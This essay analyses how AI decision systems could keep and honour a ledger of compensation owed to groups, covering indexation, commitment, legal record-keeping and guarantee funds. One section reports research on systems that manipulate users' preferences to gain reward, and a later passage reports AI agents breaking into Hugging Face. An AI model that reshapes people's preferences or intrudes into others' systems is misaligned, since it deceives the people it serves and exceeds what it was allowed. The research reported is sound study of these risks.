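The old purchases cost 100 then and 125 now, so the debt rises from 100 to 125 under a Laspeyres index. The new purchases cost 100 now but would have cost 140 then, so it falls to about 71 under a Paasche index. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, gives about 94. Economists call the lack of a single correct answer the index-number problem. It arises because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap.

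If the debt is meant to repair a loss, the old purchases are the better basis for indexing it, because they are what South went without. The 125 pays for them in full and is if anything slightly generous, because South could buy more bus services instead. Indexation only preserves the value of the debt, so interest for the risk that the system is stopped would be added separately. There is no good way to index for a service that didn't exist when the loss occurred, and indexation assumes that South still wants the same things.

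### When South no longer wants what it was denied

South lost a library. Its residents now read on their phones and would rather have a swimming pool.

| | Worth to South at the time of the loss | Worth to South now |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 2 |
| Swimming pool | 3 | 10 |

Repaying the residents according to their old preferences means building the library. The ledger records 10 and clears the debt of 4, but the residents get only 2, less than a compromise would have given them. Repaying them according to their new preferences means building the pool, which is worth 6 more to them than the guarantee. This clears the debt in the ledger and actually compensates the residents.

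However, people's new preferences are a poor guide to the size of the original loss. Residents who have lost interest in the matter might value that loss at 1, and the operator would then owe them less because time had passed. It is more defensible to value the loss by the preferences people had when they bore it, and the repayment by the preferences they have when they receive it.

A right to choose lets South pick the project for one decision. The operator doesn't have to estimate what the pool is worth, and South can't complain that it got the wrong thing. But the right is a unit of influence, so its value would also triple under the better model. South could save it for the decision in which North has most to lose, unless the operator limits it to decisions of ordinary size. South's residents would also need a way to choose among themselves, and the result may depend on the wording of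 the question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, though the odds were the same. They conclude that asking people for their preferences helps to form those preferences.

### Making a debt cheaper by changing minds

If repayment is measured by its current worth to South, the operator or the system can repay with less by changing what South wants. The formal treatment of this problem largely began with *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Its model adds a variable θ, the person's state of mind, to the usual description of a decision problem. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can bring different rewards under different values of θ.

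In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him so that he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

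The two-district example fits this pattern. Suppose the system spends one round, in which nobody benefits, persuading South that the compromise is worth 9 instead of 4. Every later compromise then yields a total of 13, while the projects still yield 10. Over T rounds, persuasion yields 13(T − 1) and alternation yields 10T, so persuasion yields more when T is at least 5. A single compromise would also clear South's debt of 4, because it would count as 5 above the guarantee. A system must plan ahead to compensate groups over time, but planning ahead also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably prevent manipulation, since the reward from clickbait is immediate and the damage comes later.

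Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. Five of them translate readily into rules for a ledger.

| Whose preferences count | Effect on the ledger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Losses keep their old value, repayments get their present value | Rewards influence |
| The person at the end | The operator revalues every entry | Rewards influence even more |
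| The person at the start | Old preferences govern repayment | Holds people to views they have left behind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Repayment ignores changes the system caused | Needs a guess at that history, and rules out improvement |
| Every version of the person | The system may act only if all versions prefer this to no system | May permit nothing but inaction |

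The last rule would block persuading South if the groups would have used alternation without the system, because South's earlier self would get at most 4 per round from the compromises, compared with an average of 5 from alternation.

Later work has widened the problem more than it has solved it. Klassen and colleagues observe that a population with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which gives a system a reason to make people's preferences more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines whole populations rather than a single user, including how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a user comes to adopt the system's objectives through long interaction. Kanwal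 and Tran propose treating alignment as control over how preferences develop, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. None of these papers tests a ledger of debts.

South's preferences can shift in the operator's favour without anyone persuading its residents. After waiting 15 years for a library, they may stop asking for one. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that preferences formed under inequality cannot be taken at face value. An operator can guard against both problems by recording the value of a loss when it happens and having an outside body ask residents what they want now. If South's interest in the library has fallen much faster than interest among similar people whom the system doesn't serve, the operator should not use the fall to justify a smaller repayment.

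### When the groups themselves change

The debt owed to a group can also change when the group's size changes. Suppose South's 40 residents are short by 4 each, or 160 in all. If South's population doubles, the operator can keep the total at 160, which is 2 each, or keep the average at 4, which raises the total to 320. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms support using averages, since one of them requires that copying the whole population leave differences in inefficiency unchanged. That requirement suits a measure of efficiency, but keeping the average debt constant would give newcomers a claim to losses they never bore. The total is therefore the better figure to keep, unless the newcomers also go without the library.

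Merging districts can erase a debt. If South joins East, where 60 residents are each 4 ahead of their guarantee, the combined district has a surplus of 80 and nobody appears to be short. The operator should keep the two balances separate until it has settled South's debt. When individuals move, whether they keep a claim should depend on what they lost. A family that missed a year of home care keeps its claim if it moves to North, while a claim to a missing library belongs to whoever lives near the empty site.

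Groups' preferences can also converge. Suppose that after North's first win, both districts come to prefer the same new project, worth 10 to each. One round of it brings South's total to 10, above its guarantee of 8, which clears the debt without North giving anything up. North's total is still 10 higher, and will remain so as long as the districts agree. If the ledger required equal totals, the system could close that gap only by choosing something worse for North, and perhaps for South too.

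## Whether operators can be believed when they promise to pay later

An accurate balance in a sensible unit doesn't help South unless the operator acts on it. Before the first round, the operator has a reason to promise compensation, because the promise may persuade South's residents to accept North's project. Once North has its project and South has taken the loss, choosing South's project would annoy North's residents and gain the operator nothing. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, meaning that the operator wants to make it beforehand and break it afterwards. If South's residents expect this, they have no reason to accept the loss.

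### When keeping the promise pays

The operator may still pay if it needs South again. South's residents can answer its surveys honestly, use its services and accept later decisions without going to court, or they can stop doing so. Let c be what repaying South costs the operator, v what South's cooperation is worth to the operator in each later round, and δ the probability that another round follows (1 − p in the earlier notation). Suppose that South stops cooperating for good after a broken promise. An operator that defaults saves c now and loses v in every later round, an expected loss of δv + δ²v + …, or δv/(1 − δ). It therefore pays only if

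c ≤ δv / (1 − δ).

A promise that meets this condition is self-enforcing, meaning the operator keeps it without outside pressure. Suppose c is 4 and v is 0.5. At δ = 0.9 the right side is 4.5, so the operator pays. At δ = 0.8 it is 2, so the operator defaults. The threshold is δ = c/(c + v), or about 0.89, at which the operator expects eight more rounds after this one. The cost c need not equal the debt of 4 to South. For a council whose voters mostly live in North, the votes lost by building a library in South may matter far more than the money spent.

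The condition covers a single debt. A system that alternates creates a new debt to South every second round, so the operator must also count later repayments. The expected total of all repayments is c/(1 − δ²), and the condition becomes c ≤ δ(1 + δ)v. At δ = 0.9 and c = 4, South's cooperation must be worth at least 2.34 per round, compared with 0.44 for the single debt. Even if the system were certain to continue, v would have to be at least 2.

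The limit still applies if the operator pays in instalments. At δ = 0.8, the operator would be willing to pay up to 0.4 in every round indefinitely, and ten payments of that size would add up to 4. But the system has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting until the tenth, and the expected total over all rounds is still 2.

### A known last round

In the last round the operator has no later cooperation to lose, so it pays nothing. If South cooperates only in return for later payment, it won't cooperate in that round either. The operator then has nothing to lose by defaulting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Once everyone knows the end date, however distant, the operator won't keep a promise it would have kept if the end were uncertain.

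Real residents may not reason that far back, and may instead cooperate until the operator breaks a promise. In that case, an operator that defaults with m rounds left after the present one loses m · v, so it has reason to pay a debt of 4 only if m is at least 8. Six months' notice of a model's retirement leaves six monthly decisions, in which South's cooperation is worth only 3. Such notice gives the operator time to clear the debt but can remove its reason to do so.

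However, whether the promise can be believed depends on how long South and the operator will deal with each other, and one model may be in use for only a small part of that time. A council that moves to a successor model will still need South next year. The model's retirement date makes the promise hard to believe if the operator is leaving too, or if residents will treat the new model as a fresh start.

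### Groups with little to withhold

The condition protects groups in proportion to what they can withhold. Suppose the same operator deals with a business district, with South and with a group of recent migrants who cannot vote.

| Group | Value of its cooperation per round | Largest repayment cost the operator would bear at δ = 0.9 | The same at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business district | 2 | 18 | 8 |
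| South | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Recent migrants | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The migrants are probably also the group that loses most often, for the same reason. A longer horizon helps them very little, because δ would have to be about 0.976, or 40 further rounds, to make a repayment cost of 4 worthwhile.

The groups could protect themselves better by acting together. If all three withdrew their cooperation whenever the operator cheated any of them, it would lose 23.4 by defaulting at δ = 0.9, which is enough to protect even the migrants. But each group would have to know about defaults against the others and care about them. North's residents gain when the operator fails to repay South, so they are unlikely to join in.

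### Replacing the model as a way to default

An operator can try to leave its bad reputation behind with the old model. It announces that the previous system had problems and that the new one treats everybody equally from now on. Let r be the cost of the replacement and q the probability that South then cooperates as if nothing had happened. The operator pays its debt only if

c ≤ r + (1 − q) · δv / (1 − δ).

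If δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and the upgrade is free, the right side falls from 4.5 to 2.25, and the operator no longer pays. Operators change models regularly anyway, so r may be close to zero, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a default from an ordinary upgrade. Publishing the opening balances at every handover lets them see the difference.

Replacement can also work in South's favour if South's residents decide who is replaced. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who can punish a politician only by voting him out. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's past results and either keeps him or draws a new politician from a large pool. The incumbent then works or shirks, and voters see only a noisy signal of what he did. Some politicians are good and always work. The others are opportunists, who value office at 1 per period and lose κ of that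 if they work. Voters think only about the present period and lose little by replacing an incumbent, and nobody who loses office returns.

By analogy, working means repaying a debt when it falls due. With two signals, pass and fail, each correct with probability q, voters can give opportunists enough reason to work in every period only if the opportunists' discount factor is at least

κ / (q − (1 − q)(1 − κ)).

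If the burden of working equals half the value of holding office, the lowest discount factor at which an office-holder will work is 0.59 when signals are 90 per cent accurate, 0.71 at 80 per cent and 0.91 at 70 per cent. At 60 per cent, even a perfectly patient office-holder will not work.

Kartik and colleagues prove that voters can do worse in the long run where this condition holds than where it fails. Where it holds, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody can improve on by changing only their own part) in which every incumbent always works. But there is another in which shirking recurs forever, and voters sometimes dismiss incumbents with good records because they expect an opportunist with such a record to start shirking. Where the condition fails, some shirking is inevitable at first, but every equilibrium ends in permanent effort. Voters eventually see enough bad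 results from each opportunist to remove him. Each good politician, however, has some chance of earning a reputation so strong that voters never remove him, and eventually one does.

Kartik and colleagues don't show that this happens quickly, and their result requires good types in the pool and incumbents who can stay in office. If every politician is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them shirk. If incumbents sometimes leave for other reasons, their discount factor is multiplied by the probability of surviving each period. With signals that are 70 per cent accurate, an opportunist with a factor of 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.91, but a 10 per cent chance of leaving lowers the factor to 0.855, so the condition fails. Permanent effort is also impossible then, because even good incumbents eventually leave.

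Part of this applies if residents can replace the operator, for instance by voting out a council or ending a contractor's licence. But all the voters in the model want the incumbent to work, whereas North's residents may prefer an operator that doesn't repay South. With 60 votes out of 100, they could remove one that did. Voting out an operator that defaults also leaves the old debt unpaid unless its successor takes over the ledger.

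If the operator can replace the model but cannot itself be replaced, an operator that chooses to default stays in charge. It can try models until it finds one that reliably honours the ledger or, if it doesn't want to honour it, one that overlooks South. South's residents should therefore keep the record of kept and broken promises under the operator's name, even when the model changes.

### Why a majority may cancel the deal

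Economists know this problem best from reforms that help most people at the expense of some. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example that works out as follows for 100 voters. Forty work in an industry that a trade reform would help, and each would gain 0.2. The other 60 work in an industry that would shrink. Twenty of them would switch industries and also gain 0.2, while 40 would lose 0.2, but nobody knows beforehand who would be in which group. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 0.067 on average, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have supported it once it was in place.

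Compensating the losers could get the reform passed, but only if voters believe the winners will pay. The winners gain 12 in total and the losers lose 8. If each winner handed over 0.133, the losers would break even and every winner would still be 0.067 ahead. Each of the 60 uncertain voters could then expect to gain 0.022 and would vote for the reform. Once it is in force, however, the 60 winners are a majority, and each can save 0.133 by cancelling the transfer. Fernandez and Rodrik warn in their conclusion that the later majority may go back on such a deal, though they don't model this and note that the answer depends on the particular bargain. If voters foresee the cancellation, they reject the reform again, and the would-be winners miss out on the total of 4 they would have kept after compensating the losers.

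Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argues against a political version of the Coase theorem, which would predict that groups bargain their way to the most efficient policy and share the gains, whoever holds power. Acemoglu argues that people in power cannot bind themselves not to use that power later, and no authority above them can enforce the bargain. Handing over power wouldn't solve this, because the new holders couldn't be trusted to pay the old ones either. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some had more of these than others, and even if using them meant redistributing power.

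Designers can allow for the problem from the start. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, consider a designer who can bind itself for the present round but not for later ones. Its plan must make participants willing to take part and answer honestly, and must include only steps that the designer will still want to take when the time comes. Applied to Blanchard and Jaillet's promised utilities, this would limit each promise to what the operator will be willing to deliver, which may be much less than it is able to deliver. Honest answers also become harder to get, because if South admits that it would settle for a small park, the operator can use that to offer it only a small park next year.

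### A compensation programme that lapsed

Compensation promised in law can fail to reach many of the people eligible for it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a United States programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, offered training, weekly income support and some smaller benefits. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that about half of eligible workers received a significant service. More than 90 per cent of these participants received income support, but only about half received training, or roughly a quarter of everyone eligible. A summary in the U.S. Department of Labor's *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* puts the share of participants who received training somewhat higher, at 60 per cent, and reports that 14 per cent used a tax credit for health insurance. State agencies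 had obtained lists of eligible workers and written to them, so lack of notice does not obviously explain the low take-up.

Whether the programme made participants better off depends on how long researchers follow them. D'Amico and Schochet found that participants' total income over four years, even including the payments, was lower than that of similar unemployed workers. Many participants had spent much of that time in training and then looked for work during a severe recession. Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to more or less lenient investigators. In data on 300,000 workers, approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

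The programme then ended on 1 July 2022. From that date, the law barred the government from approving new groups of workers and cut off workers in approved groups who still had their jobs. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists about 1,925 such workers at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the department had no power to begin. In September 2026 the department still could not approve new groups, although workers in approved groups who had lost their jobs by the end of June 2022 might still be able to claim.

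The timing of earlier renewals fits the self-enforcement condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress historically renewed and expanded the TAA programmes alongside laws that lowered tariffs, when it needed the consent of those who might lose. This is only a pattern, and the lapse may have had other causes. In March 2026, U.S. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) to bring the programmes back.

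TAA provided money and training, whereas a city would repay South through later decisions, so the comparison has limits. It still suggests that the operator should repay recorded debts automatically, without making South apply. The rules should also state what happens to existing claims if the programme ends.

### What AI developers have done with their own promises

The best-known promises by AI developers concern safety. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change because of competition. A pause sets a company back more when its rivals carry on, so c had grown, and Anthropic had kept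 the right to rewrite the promise.

Developers have also made sacrifices that nobody could force on them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face a month earlier, so it had an unusual amount of trust to win back.

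On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators and coordination across the industry, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed that the pace needed managing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A joint promise can lower c for everyone, since no signatory falls behind by keeping it as long as the others do the same, but an unenforceable accord imposes no penalty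 on the first company to leave.

All this is weak evidence about compensation. A developer makes a safety pledge to the public at large and largely judges for itself when the pledge applies. A compensation ledger records the group, the amount and ideally a due date, so default is easier to spot. The operator may also be a city that licenses the model rather than the developer. Still, a company can rewrite its own policy in either case, so a promise of compensation that appears only in that policy is no more reliable than the company's continuing interest in keeping it.

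### Making default expensive

An operator that wants South to believe it can arrange to lose something at once if it defaults. If that loss is L, the condition becomes

c ≤ L + δv / (1 − δ).

L must be at least 2 when c = 4, v = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. This minimum rises to 4, the full value of c, if the round is known to be the last or if the group's cooperation is worth nothing to the operator.

| Remedy | What it takes to secure a repayment costing 4 in the last round | Main weakness |
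|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 4, held outside the operator's control | Money may be a poor substitute for a library |
| Penalty | 4 if enforcement is certain, 16 if its probability is 25% | South may see none of it, and a bankrupt operator can't pay |
| Enforceable right | A court that can order the project or equivalent damages | Suing is expensive, and a legislature can repeal the right |
| Published balances | Not enough alone | A majority may welcome the default |
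| Payment in advance | Nothing, since no debt remains | Needs early rounds with something to spare |

Of these, only payment in advance removes the need for a promise, but a city whose first decision is its largest has no earlier surplus to draw on. An enforceable right is more useful to a group with lawyers than to one without, unless an association or public body can sue on the group's behalf. The right should also cover losses already in the ledger if the programme closes, because TAA left thousands of approved workers with nothing when it closed.

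Publishing balances costs little and makes the other remedies work better. It lets a court or the holder of a deposit see when payment is due, and makes an operator's record easier to judge. In Kartik and colleagues' model, raising the accuracy of voters' signals from 70 to 80 per cent lowers the patience opportunists need from 0.91 to 0.71. Publication does much less for a small group whose losses please everyone else.

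A deposit can secure repayment even in the last round and for groups with nothing to withhold. To deter default, it must be at least as large as the operator's cost of repaying. To compensate South fully, it must be worth at least as much to South as the debt. These amounts can differ, so the operator should deposit enough for both. A deposit also needn't discourage anyone from shutting down an unsafe system. If the deposit equals the cost of repayment, the operator loses the same amount whether it repays South in the next round and gets the deposit back, or stops the system and forfeits the deposit. The main expense is tying up the money, and a debt cap limits how much the operator has to set aside.

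## Who should hold the ledger

A deposit secures South's claim only if someone other than the operator holds it, and the same may be true of the ledger. Honouring a debt involves four jobs:

- recording losses, so that after North's first win someone enters 0 for South against a guarantee of 4
- deciding how much the operator owes, for instance whether a cancelled library counts as a benefit
- making the system pay, by turning the balance into a different decision
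- standing good for the debt, by giving South something of equal value if the system stops before South's turn.

Recording what is owed requires access to every decision and its results, while making the system compensate groups requires control over the software. An operator normally has both, but it is badly placed to decide what it owes because it could reduce its debts by choosing a convenient unit of measurement or group boundary. Bachmann and colleagues exclude whoever controls an AI system from its stakeholders, since that party decides how the system responds to everyone else. They would leave the weight of each group to a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. Guaranteeing the compensation requires money that will remain available if the operator fails.

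### Five holders and five events

Suppose the system owes South 12 and a single party holds the ledger. The table rates whether South's claim would survive each of five events. "Safe" means that the record and the duty to compensate South both continue without anyone making a new decision, and "conditional" means that something else must also go right. Nobody has tested these arrangements on an AI system, so the ratings are judgements by analogy.

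| Holder | Retraining | Change of supplier | Fork | Operator's insolvency | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Conditional | Lost | Conditional | Lost | Conditional |
| Operator | Safe | Conditional | Safe | Mostly lost | Conditional |
| Public body | Safe | Safe | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Independent trustee | Safe | Safe | Conditional | Safe up to the deposit | Safe up to the deposit |
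| Groups, through claims | Safe | Safe | Safe | Conditional | Conditional |

The model is the least reliable place to keep the ledger. Retraining can erase a learned tilt toward South or change how the model responds to a ledger, and a replacement from another supplier will have learned neither. Copying the model also copies the debt, so South may be compensated several times at other districts' expense. If an insolvent operator shuts the model down, South has nothing to claim from it, because a model has no money and can't legally owe anything. A newly elected government can also order retraining without changing a law or telling South.

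An operator that keeps the ledger in its own database still owes a debt of 12 to South after retraining the model, and it can divide that debt among copies because it controls them all. Changing supplier is riskier because the old supplier may have the logs that support the figure. If the operator becomes insolvent, South becomes one creditor among many and would have to persuade a court or an administrator to put a price on its claim to decisions that nobody will make. A change of government may not affect a contractor with a binding agreement, but if the council itself is the operator, its new leaders can rewrite the compensation policy.

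A public body, such as an audit office, keeps its records whatever happens to the model or the supplier, provided that the operator reports the system's decisions. If the system is copied, reports from the copies may arrive late, and two copies may compensate a group for the same loss before they do. If the operator fails, the body still has the record, but it can help South only if it has a budget for compensation or power over the next operator. A new government can also cut the body's funding, replace its head or abolish it.

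An independent trustee depends on the same reports and has the same difficulty with forks. But property it holds on trust for South generally stays out of an insolvent operator's estate, so other creditors can't take it. A new government can stop paying into the trust, but it would usually need legislation or a lawsuit to take back what is already there. The trust protects only what has been deposited, so if the trustee holds 4 and the debt is 12, South has no security for the other 8.

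The operator could also give South a claim that South can enforce in court or trade. Copying the system doesn't copy the claim, and replacing the model or its supplier doesn't affect it. But if the operator is insolvent, an unsecured claim is worth no more than any other unsecured promise it made, and a legislature can change the law that makes the claim enforceable.

If claims can be traded, South could exchange its claim for something it values more. However, if buyers think the operator is only 50% likely to pay, a claim of 12 will sell for about 6, and the operator could then buy back its own debt at half price. The rules should therefore bar operators from buying claims at a discount. They should also specify who may sell, since a sale by today's residents binds people who move to South later.

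### How long the EU AI Act keeps records

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 does not require a record of what each group gained or lost, so an operator could comply without recording that South got nothing.

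The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and is called the operator here. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 of the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, sets the same minimum for providers.

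Six months may be shorter than the life of a debt. The next table uses the original two-district example, with a guarantee of 4.

| Decisions | From South's first loss to full repayment | How long before repayment the operator may delete the first log |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, alternating | 1 month | It must still have the log |
| Monthly, nine losses and then six wins | 14 months | 8 months |
| Yearly, alternating | 12 months | 6 months |
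| Yearly, three losses and then two wins | 48 months | 42 months |

A city that chooses one project a year could therefore delete the evidence of South's loss when South is only halfway through its wait. If the operator has promised compensation, the "appropriate" period arguably lasts as long as the debt. An operator can remove the doubt by promising to keep each log until the debt is repaid and the time for objections has passed.

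Article 18 requires providers to keep technical and quality-management documents for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These documents would outlast most debts, but they describe how the provider designed and checked the system rather than what it decided. If a provider goes bankrupt, each member state determines how the authorities keep access to the documents, but Article 19 has no such rule for logs. Article 21 lets authorities request a provider's logs but gives South's residents no similar right.

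None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, set new start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as decisions about who is eligible for public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19 for some product-related systems where other EU law gives equivalent protection. A system that only chooses between a library and a park is probably not high-risk, so its operator may never have to keep these records.

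The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance with the Act. Such an order could stop an operator from deleting logs on schedule, but the power mainly covers systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms. A council that uses another company's model remains under national supervision. Another provision requires the original provider to give documentation and technical access to a company that takes over its legal role, for instance by substantially modifying the system, but it does not require a former supplier to give its logs to the competitor that replaced it.

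### When a debt passes to a successor

If a council replaces its model, the council remains the debtor. The position is less clear if the operator is a contractor that fails and sells its software and database to another company. In the United States, the buyer of a company's assets does not normally take on its liabilities. The law firm Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* lists four exceptions:

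- The buyer agrees to take them on, expressly or by implication.
- The deal is in substance a merger.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller.
- The deal is meant to defraud the seller's creditors.

Creditors may have to go to court to find out whether an exception applies. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* describes how two buyers acquired the assets of Hunter Boot USA without taking on its lease. The landlord sued both for the unpaid rent. The trial court dismissed the complaint, but an appeal court reversed the dismissal and let the case proceed on the theory that the buyers were a mere continuation of the old company. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, an Indiana appeal court gave weight to the whole management team having stayed on, but its opinion lost its legal force when the state's Supreme Court took up the case.

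A buyer does not become liable for debts just by acquiring the record of them. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) mentions an Ohio case in which a company had bought a list of warranties, and the court held that the purchase alone did not imply that the company had assumed the warranty liabilities. By analogy, a new operator could own a ledger showing a debt of 12 to South without owing South anything.

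Legislators can reverse this default. Under a 2001 EU directive, employees' contracts and existing rights normally pass to whoever takes over the business, although the protection is weaker if the old employer is bankrupt. A city can get a similar result by requiring every new operator to accept the ledger's existing balances in a written contract.

In English law, a public authority's promise can also create a "legitimate expectation". In 1993 a health authority moved Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients to Mardon House and promised them a home there for as long as they chose. The authority later decided to close Mardon House. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that breaking the promise was an abuse of power because no overriding public interest justified it.

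The court took into account that the promise mattered greatly to a few people and that keeping it would probably have only financial consequences. A ledger entry that names South and an amount is closer to such a promise than a general policy of treating districts fairly would be. But a district has thousands of residents, and courts are more reluctant to intervene when a promise would restrict policy for so many. The expectation survives an election because the authority remains the same legal body, but Parliament can override the expectation by statute.

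Cancelling a debt by statute can violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Stran Greek Refineries won an arbitration award against Greece over a contract made under the former military government. Greece voided the award by statute in 1987, and in 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated the company's property rights. The award was already final and binding, which suggests that South would be safer with an enforceable amount than with a balance in a policy document.

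### A fund outside the decision-maker

Britain's Pension Protection Fund is a working model of a guarantor. The Pensions Act 2004 created it to protect members of schemes that promise a set pension. If an employer becomes insolvent and its scheme can't pay at least what the fund would, the fund takes over the scheme's assets and pays the members. In general, members who have already reached their scheme's pension age receive their full pension and the others receive 90 per cent. The fund's money comes from the schemes it has taken over, levies on other schemes, recoveries from insolvent employers and investment returns.

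A similar fund could cover debts to groups when a system stops for good. Suppose ten cities each run one system and owe 12, and each system has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. An annual levy of 1.2 per city raises 12, enough to cover the one failure expected each year. But if all ten systems depend on the same commercial model and its developer withdraws it, the fund could face claims of 120 at once. It would need reserves, or backing from a government that can borrow.

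The levy should rise with the debt and the risk that the system will be stopped, so that an operator pays more if it lets debts build up. The fund should be able to finance South's project directly instead of paying out money. The fund would still depend on good records, because it can't pay a debt that nobody entered in the ledger.

### Objections to an institutional ledger

A ledger protects only the groups it lists. Suppose half of each district's residents own their homes and half rent, and each project gives 20 to every owner in the district and nothing to the renters. The district average is 10, so after two rounds the ledger shows no debt even though no renter has received anything. The problem is worse if an institution holds the ledger and needs a new law to change the categories. Regular reviews would help, and so would letting any large enough group request its own account. But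 every group guarantee has this problem to some extent, and only a guaranteed minimum for each individual avoids it.

**Later majorities.** If a council makes four large decisions per term and owes South 12, new councillors take office with two of the four already committed. This burden is not unusual, since governments often leave debts and contracts to their successors, and North has already had its projects. Voters should still be able to end the guarantee for future decisions.

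The amended AI Act contains a useful model for renewal. It gives the Commission certain five-year powers to supplement the Act. The Commission must report on these powers at least nine months before they expire. They then continue for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the expiry date. Either institution can revoke the powers at any time, but measures already in force remain valid.

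For a city, this would mean that the guarantee continues unless the council votes to end it, and that the city still owes any existing debts after such a vote. North's voters could end the guarantee straight after winning the first round, but the city would still owe South 4. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the opposite default. It ended unless renewed, and workers lost access when it lapsed.

**Lobbying.** A debt of 12 is worth two projects, so South has reason to spend heavily on getting a loss into the ledger, and North on keeping it out. But districts already lobby over the projects, and a dispute about an entry is narrower than one about who deserves a library. A published formula and a short deadline for objections would narrow it further. The public body should also enter losses itself, so that groups without good lawyers aren't left out.

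**Sensitive data.** Unlike district totals, balances for ethnic or religious groups, or for disabled people, may require data that EU law specially protects. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct certain biases when strictly necessary. Its conditions fit an external ledger poorly, because no other party may have access to the data, and the holder must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It is unclear whether a bias counts as corrected while the group is still waiting for compensation.

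An operator could keep the individual data and send a trustee only the totals for groups large enough that nobody can be identified. This protects privacy but makes the totals hard to verify, because an outside auditor may not be allowed to see the individual data. Once the operator has deleted that data, nobody can recalculate the balance.

The most serious objection is that a trustee's record changes nothing if the model keeps choosing North's project. The institution therefore needs some control over what happens after the model chooses. If a project costs money, the city treasury can withhold the funds until someone has checked the decision against the ledger. For other decisions, staff can do this check before the decision takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them disregard, override or reverse the output. Staff can use that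 power to enforce the ledger, but the article doesn't require them to.

Fines are less direct. The AI Office can make an operator's commitments binding and, if the operator breaks them, charge periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of the operator's average daily income or turnover per day. But these commitments concern compliance with the AI Act, which does not require anyone to repay South, and the penalties go into the EU's general budget.

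### A floor for serious losses and a ledger for the rest

A mixed design would use a floor in each decision to prevent serious losses and a ledger to handle the rest. A loss is serious if no later decision could restore what the person lost. The public body should list the protected essentials in advance, because an operator could otherwise call a loss minor after causing it. A program outside the model would first remove every option that breaches the floor, then use the ledger to choose among the others.

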